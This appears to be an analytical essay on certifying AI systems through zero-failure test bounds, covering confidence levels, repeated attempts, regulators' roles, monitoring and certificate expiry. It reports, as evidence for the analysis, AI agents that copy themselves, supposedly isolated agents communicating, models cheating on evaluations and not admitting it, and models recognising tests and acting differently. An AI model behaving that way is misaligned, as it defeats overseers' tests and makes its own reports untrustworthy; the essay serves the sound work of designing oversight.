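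The test record may rule out a high failure rate. A system that failed once in 1,000 uses could not realistically pass three billion independent tests, and even one that failed once in 100 million uses would almost certainly fail at least one of them. But the record rules out high rates only if the tests resembled real use. If the 5% includes doubt about that, more clean tests of the same kind will not reduce that doubt. The developer should report the number of tests, the number of failures and the operating conditions along with the threshold and confidence level.

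For a catastrophe, the risk from the remaining doubt can exceed the permitted risk. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that a system's extinction risk is below one in a billion a year, but thinks the risk would be 10% a year if that belief were wrong. The expert's overall estimate is then about 0.5% a year, five million times Russell's stricter limit.

### How developers can undermine the choice

A developer can undermine a confidence level by testing until an agent passes. An agent just above the threshold has a 5% chance of passing each time it takes a test at 95% confidence. The chance that it has passed at least once is 40% after 10 attempts and 64% after 20.

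Levy and Perl's scheme includes a loop of this kind. If the braking system fails certification, the developer finds the conditions responsible, such as certain angles of glare, retrains the system and tests it again. They say this suits software that companies update continually, but they do not correct for the repeated attempts. Retraining may make the system safer, so this is more defensible than rerunning the same test. But as long as the failure rate stays above the threshold, every attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The developer also needs new test inputs each time, since a system retrained on the old ones may have learned to handle only those.

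Splitting α among the attempts solves the statistical problem. The regulator could allow 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous share for each later one, so the total never exceeds 5% however many attempts the developer makes. At a threshold of one in a million, the first attempt requires 3.7 million clean tests and the tenth requires 9.9 million.

This works only if the regulator knows about every attempt. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of validated safety cases that would let oversight bodies trace changes between versions. A registry that held only successes would omit the failed attempts that came before them, so developers should have to register each test before it begins, as medical journals require for clinical trials.

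Choosing α after seeing the results causes a similar problem, because any number of tests without a failure meets any threshold at some confidence level. Suppose a developer runs two million tests without a failure. At 95% confidence, the bound is 1.5 in a million, which is above the threshold of one in a million. The developer could instead correctly report a bound of one in a million at 86% confidence. With only 100,000 tests and no failures, the developer could claim the same bound at just under 10% confidence.

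Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and that setting the limit in advance prevents this. But in a test-based scheme, a company can still bias the measurement by choosing easy tasks or defining failure narrowly, so the regulator should also set the tasks and the definition in advance.

When enough agents are tested, some will be wrongly certified even if every developer is honest. Of 1,000 agents just above the threshold, about 50 would pass at 95% confidence. To keep the chance of any wrong certificate below 5%, the regulator would need an α of one in 20,000 for each agent, which takes 9.9 million clean tests per agent instead of three million. A single product can cause the same problem, because Levy and Perl require a new certificate after every material update. If a developer releases such an update every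 week and every version is just above the threshold, there is a 93% chance that at least one version passes within a year.

The failures that the certificates permit also add up across agents. If 1,000 certified agents each copied themselves once every ten years, they would make about 100 copies a year.

### Who should choose

Levy and Perl leave the choice of an acceptable failure probability to a public authority, and only the checking to the developer's engineers. They compare the threshold to a speed limit, because setting one means accepting some accidents in return for faster travel. Engineers can work out what would be lost under a stricter limit, but engineering expertise doesn't determine how many deaths are acceptable. Separating the two roles also makes a certificate easy to challenge, because anyone with access to the system can retest it against the same published threshold.

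The authority should also choose the confidence level. Levy and Perl do not list it among the parameters the authority must fix, and they mention 99% only as an example. The confidence level determines how often the public is exposed to a wrongly certified system, and a developer would have a reason to pick a lenient value. The authority should set the unit of failure and the forecast of use for the same reason.

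In the braking example, the regulator and the developer define the operating conditions together, which blurs the division between authority and engineers. The regulator needs the developer's knowledge of how people use the system, but it should independently check the estimated share of driving with glare or a scratched lens, because those estimates affect how strict each limit is.

Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators are the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, though they want companies to start experimenting with them now. Russell also asked governments to set acceptable levels "for each type of consequence" in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Setting these levels may be harder for AI than it was for aviation. Levy and Perl point out that AI is taking over some decisions that people used to make by instinct, such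 as those in emergency medicine, and that these decisions have no agreed failure rate and no accident record from which to calculate one.

American lawmakers have not yet taken up the question of a threshold. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports among the leading proposals in Congress, but no numerical limit on risk. The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors. Without an official threshold, an auditor can check a developer's system only against the developer's own standard, which may be no more precise than "severe harm".

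## Checking whether the bound holds in real use

A zero-failure bound depends on five assumptions, and the confidence level covers none of them. If one is false, a system's true failure rate can be far above the threshold even though the developer did the arithmetic correctly. (Some methods assume more. RoMA needs its scores to follow a bell curve, and a proof needs an accurate model of the system.)

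| Assumption | How it fails | How the failure shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test inputs resemble real ones | People bring tasks or wordings that the testers left out | Logs of real use contain tasks that are rare or absent in the tests | Draw test tasks at random from real use, or restrict the system to tested tasks |
| Trials are independent | Trials share a task or a machine, or agents communicate | Failures come in clusters, or network logs contain traffic between trials | Give each trial a new task and a clean machine |
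| The system stays the same | Someone updates the model, its instructions or its settings | Answers to a fixed set of questions change | Name the exact version and settings in the certificate, and retest after changes |
| The grader recognises failures | It labels harmful outputs as harmless | People who check a sample disagree with it | Plant known failures and count how many it catches |
| The system behaves the same in tests as in use | It recognises a test and acts more cautiously | It breaks rules more often in use than in tests | Build tests from real tasks, and monitor real use |

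### Inputs that the tests left out

Suppose one in 100,000 of the self-copying agent's real tasks is of a kind the tests left out. The tests give no information about those tasks, so in the worst case the agent copies itself on all of them. A bound of one in a million then rises to 11 in a million. A developer who wants to claim one in a million without assuming anything about untested kinds of task has to keep the share of such tasks well below one in a million.

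If the tests include every kind of task, and no kind is more than three times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use can be at most three times the tested rate. This assumes that tasks of the same kind are equally risky, which is doubtful for language models because small changes in wording can affect whether they fail.

Levy and Perl write that leading models shift between refusing and complying with harmful requests "at rates of 5–20 percent" after minor changes in wording. Their source, a 2025 study by Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues in *Beyond Benchmarks*, supports a narrower claim. The researchers put each of 160 dangerous requests into 20 formats, which differed in details such as capital letters and punctuation, and gave them to 11 open models. Another AI model graded the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the overall safety score differed by at least 5% between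 the best and worst formats, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20%. These are gaps between average scores, not the share of requests on which a model changed its answer. The models were also fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, and were not the leading systems of the time.

Newer models seem to choose more consistently. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked four recent models to choose between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They rewrote the question in 37 ways that kept its content and 31 ways that added an irrelevant sentence. The sure amount at which the models switched between the two options hardly changed for three of them, but varied by about 0.9 tokens for Claude Opus 5. These figures leave out the most variable fifth of the results, however, and a safety bound depends on the unusual cases. Mikaelson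 and colleagues also warn that choices between gambles may not predict how agents act.

A test can also differ from real use by asking each question only once, in one wording. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single tries, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

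Much of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only 89% of the time. The single-try scores are valid, but the lower figure is more relevant to a customer who needs the same job done correctly every time. Neither score estimates the failure rate in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

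A claim based on a test result may also not match what the test measured. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, gives the example of GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. The guide recommends asking what a test measured and whether that matches the claim.

### Trials that affect one another

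METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another in July 2026, which undermines the assumption that trials are independent. If 1,000 agents can share what they have learned about a test, their 1,000 clean results may provide little more evidence of safety than a single clean result.

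Survey statisticians correct for related answers by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the three million trials came in groups of 1,000 with a correlation of only 0.01, they would count as about 273,000 independent trials. The bound would rise from one in a million to roughly 11 in a million.

A developer cannot estimate ρ from a record with no failures, because there is nothing to check for clustering. The regulator therefore has to judge independence by checking whether the developer gave each trial its own task and machine, and whether anything could pass between trials.

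Contact between agents also matters after release. An average of ten copies a day could mean ten separate incidents every day, or one incident every 100 days in which 1,000 agents copy themselves together. The bound is the same in both cases, but the second is much harder to contain.

### A system that changes

Developers often change a model without changing its name. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models through conversations in August 2026, but eight of the nine names it used did not refer to a fixed version. Anyone who repeats the study with those eight names will be testing whatever versions the companies are running then.

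Even a fixed model version may behave differently depending on who runs it. *The Quine Test* (2026) compared the same model version at two providers on questions with two possible answers, and its usual answer matched on 92.5% of them. Some of the disagreement may be chance, and the researchers chose questions on which different models tend to disagree. Still, a regulator shouldn't assume that a bound measured at one provider holds at another. The certificate should state the model version, the provider, the settings, the tools and any standing instructions.

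### Failures that the grader misses

If the grader catches a share d of all failures, finding no failures in n tests limits only the rate of failures that the grader would have caught. The 95% bound on all failures is then 3/(n × d). For three million tests, this bound is 1.1 in a million if the grader catches 90% of failures, 2 in a million if it catches half, and 100 in a million if it catches 1%.

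When failures are common, automated graders can come fairly close to human judgement. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), a grader counted 61.5% of responses as harmful compliance, while people counted 66.4%. If the people were right and the grader raised no false alarms, it caught about 93% of the failures. But three responses in the same study contained a refusal followed by code for a narrower, still harmful version of the request. A grader could do much worse on a rare kind of failure that its designers never saw.

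A developer can measure d by planting known failures among the tests. If the grader catches all of 300 planted failures, its miss rate is at most about 1%, at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. This works only if the planted failures resemble the real ones. Asking the system whether it failed cannot replace this test. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five leading models tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated, and that they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time when asked.

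### Systems that recognise a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models often suspect they are being tested. This undermines the assumption that a system behaves the same in tests as in use. A model that suspects a test does not necessarily change its behaviour, but a clean test record can't rule out that it did.

Suppose an agent never copies itself when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of them. Only the other 30,000 of the three million tests are evidence of how it behaves in use, so the bound rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the record supports no bound. A developer can make tests harder to recognise by building them from recorded real tasks. The developer can also compare how often the agent breaks minor rules in tests and in use, since these violations are common enough to count.

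### Crash tests and causal theories

Stanovsky and colleagues draw the much broader conclusion from their experiment that no benchmark can currently show before release that a model is safe. They contrast AI tests with car crash tests. Engineers expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at any lower speed, because they have a theory of how damage depends on factors such as the car's speed and construction. Nobody has such a theory for deep learning, so nobody knows which changes to an input will matter. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when someone types it in capitals.

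Stanovsky and colleagues expect the objection that drugs and cars are uncertain too. They answer that when a drug or a car causes harm, scientists can correct their theory and then their tests, but in deep learning they have no theory to correct. They would therefore require human oversight of AI in high-risk uses, no matter how well it scores, and warning labels in all other uses.

Levy and Perl's paper gives the best reply, although Perl also co-wrote *Beyond Benchmarks*. Their certificate treats the model as a black box, so it needs random sampling but no causal theory. A pollster can estimate the result of an election without knowing why people vote as they do. If testers draw tasks at random from those the system will be given, the bound holds whatever happens inside the model. Testers can account for sensitivity to wording by sampling wordings as well as tasks. Medicine already relies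 on this kind of evidence. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because it worked in trials, although there is no settled explanation of how it works.

However, the reply works only for the conditions the testers sampled. Engineers can use a theory of crashes to extend a result to speeds they never tried, but sampling alone doesn't let testers extend a result to new conditions. Levy and Perl accept that a material change in real conditions immediately invalidates the certified failure rate. They also say RoMA doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and many people who reword dangerous requests are looking for a wording that works. The causal argument is therefore strong against a certificate for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users keep inventing new requests, but much weaker against one for an agent that accepts only a fixed list of tasks.

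### When a smaller bound adds nothing

Even a careful developer can't be certain that every assumption holds. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters when the stated risk is tiny. An expert who puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the risk on the condition that the argument is sound. The full probability is

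P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in 100 if it is. The possibility of a flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, to the total risk. The case where the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion, so the total is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the stated risk.

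| Stated risk | Total risk, allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Zero | 1 in 100,000 |

With these numbers, lowering the stated risk below about one in a million reduces the total risk only slightly. Going from one in a million to one in a billion takes a thousand times as many tests and reduces the total by 9%. Halving the chance of a flaw, with the stated risk still at one in a million, would reduce the total by about 45%.

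The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. One of its key analyses used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

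The collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed a flaw in its safety report. The report had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been around to observe the Earth's destruction. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year, so a flawed safety argument doesn't mean that the danger is real.

For an AI system, if each of the five assumptions had an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false would be 4.9%. If the risk of catastrophe were one in 100 when any assumption was false, the total risk would be about one in 2,000, whatever bound the developer had calculated.

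The least certain number is the risk if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. But it doesn't have to be large to matter. With a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, any value above one in a million adds more than the stated one in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes a similar calculation for the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful accelerator near Geneva. The chance of a flawed assessment, which it suggests is one in 10 or one in 100, makes up most of its upper limit on the total risk. A court could set the same kind of limit for an AI certificate without guessing the risk if the argument is flawed, but a limit that high wouldn't reassure anyone.

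One objection is that extra uncertainty could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when the stated risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so nothing could ever count as safe enough. They reply that a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each of two arguments has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 91 million.

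The arguments have to actually be independent, and two sets of tests that use the same grader are not independent. For the self-copying agent, a better pair would be a set of tests and an inspection showing that its computer has no outside connection, because a mistake in the grader would not affect the inspection.

### Monitoring, retesting and expiry

Once a system is in use, its real tasks can serve as a test set. If a monitor checks all ten million of the agent's tasks in a day and finds no copies, the result supports a bound of 0.3 in a million at 95% confidence, assuming the monitor would have caught any copy. The inputs are real, and the agent has less reason to suspect that it is being tested.

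Monitoring can also show that a bound no longer holds. An agent that copies itself at a rate of one in a million will average ten copies a day, and will make 20 or more by chance on only about one day in 290. A regulator could treat 20 copies in a day as grounds for suspending the certificate. Counting is too slow for much rarer failures. If the permitted rate is one copy in ten years and the true rate rises to ten times that, the first copy will still take a year on average to appear. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether smaller, more common accidents happen as often as the risk estimate predicts. For the agent, these could be blocked attempts to reach outside computers.

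Levy and Perl also propose a monitor to detect conditions the certificate does not cover, such as extreme weather that a braking system's tests did not include. The monitor would then switch the car to a fallback that keeps the risk as low as possible. An agent could likewise pass an unfamiliar task to a person. This prevents people from relying on the bound where it does not apply, but only if the monitor detects that the task is unfamiliar. If a failure would do irreversible harm, detecting it afterwards is too late.

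Retesting catches changes that monitoring might miss. A developer can run a fixed set of tasks every month to see whether the system has changed. They can also run new tasks sampled from the past month's use to see whether the old tests still resemble current use. Levy and Perl require a new certificate after each material update and when the way people use the system changes.

An expiry date on a certificate guards against changes that nobody has noticed. It also makes the developer responsible for showing again that the bound holds. Without an expiry date, the regulator has to find a reason to withdraw the certificate and may take decades to act, as the FDA did with Red No. 3 in food.

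How long a bound should stay valid depends on how quickly use changes. If the share of tasks that are of an untested kind grows by one in ten million each day, then after ten days those tasks could, in the worst case, double a bound of one in a million. A developer could measure that growth from its logs and use it to propose an expiry date.

A certificate can also expire after a fixed number of tasks, which limits the total number of failures as well as the rate. Suppose the failures are repairable, the bound is one in a million per task, and the regulator will accept an average of 1,000 failures per certificate. The certificate then covers a billion tasks. At ten million tasks a day, it lasts 100 days. If the agent's workload grows tenfold, it lasts 10 days.
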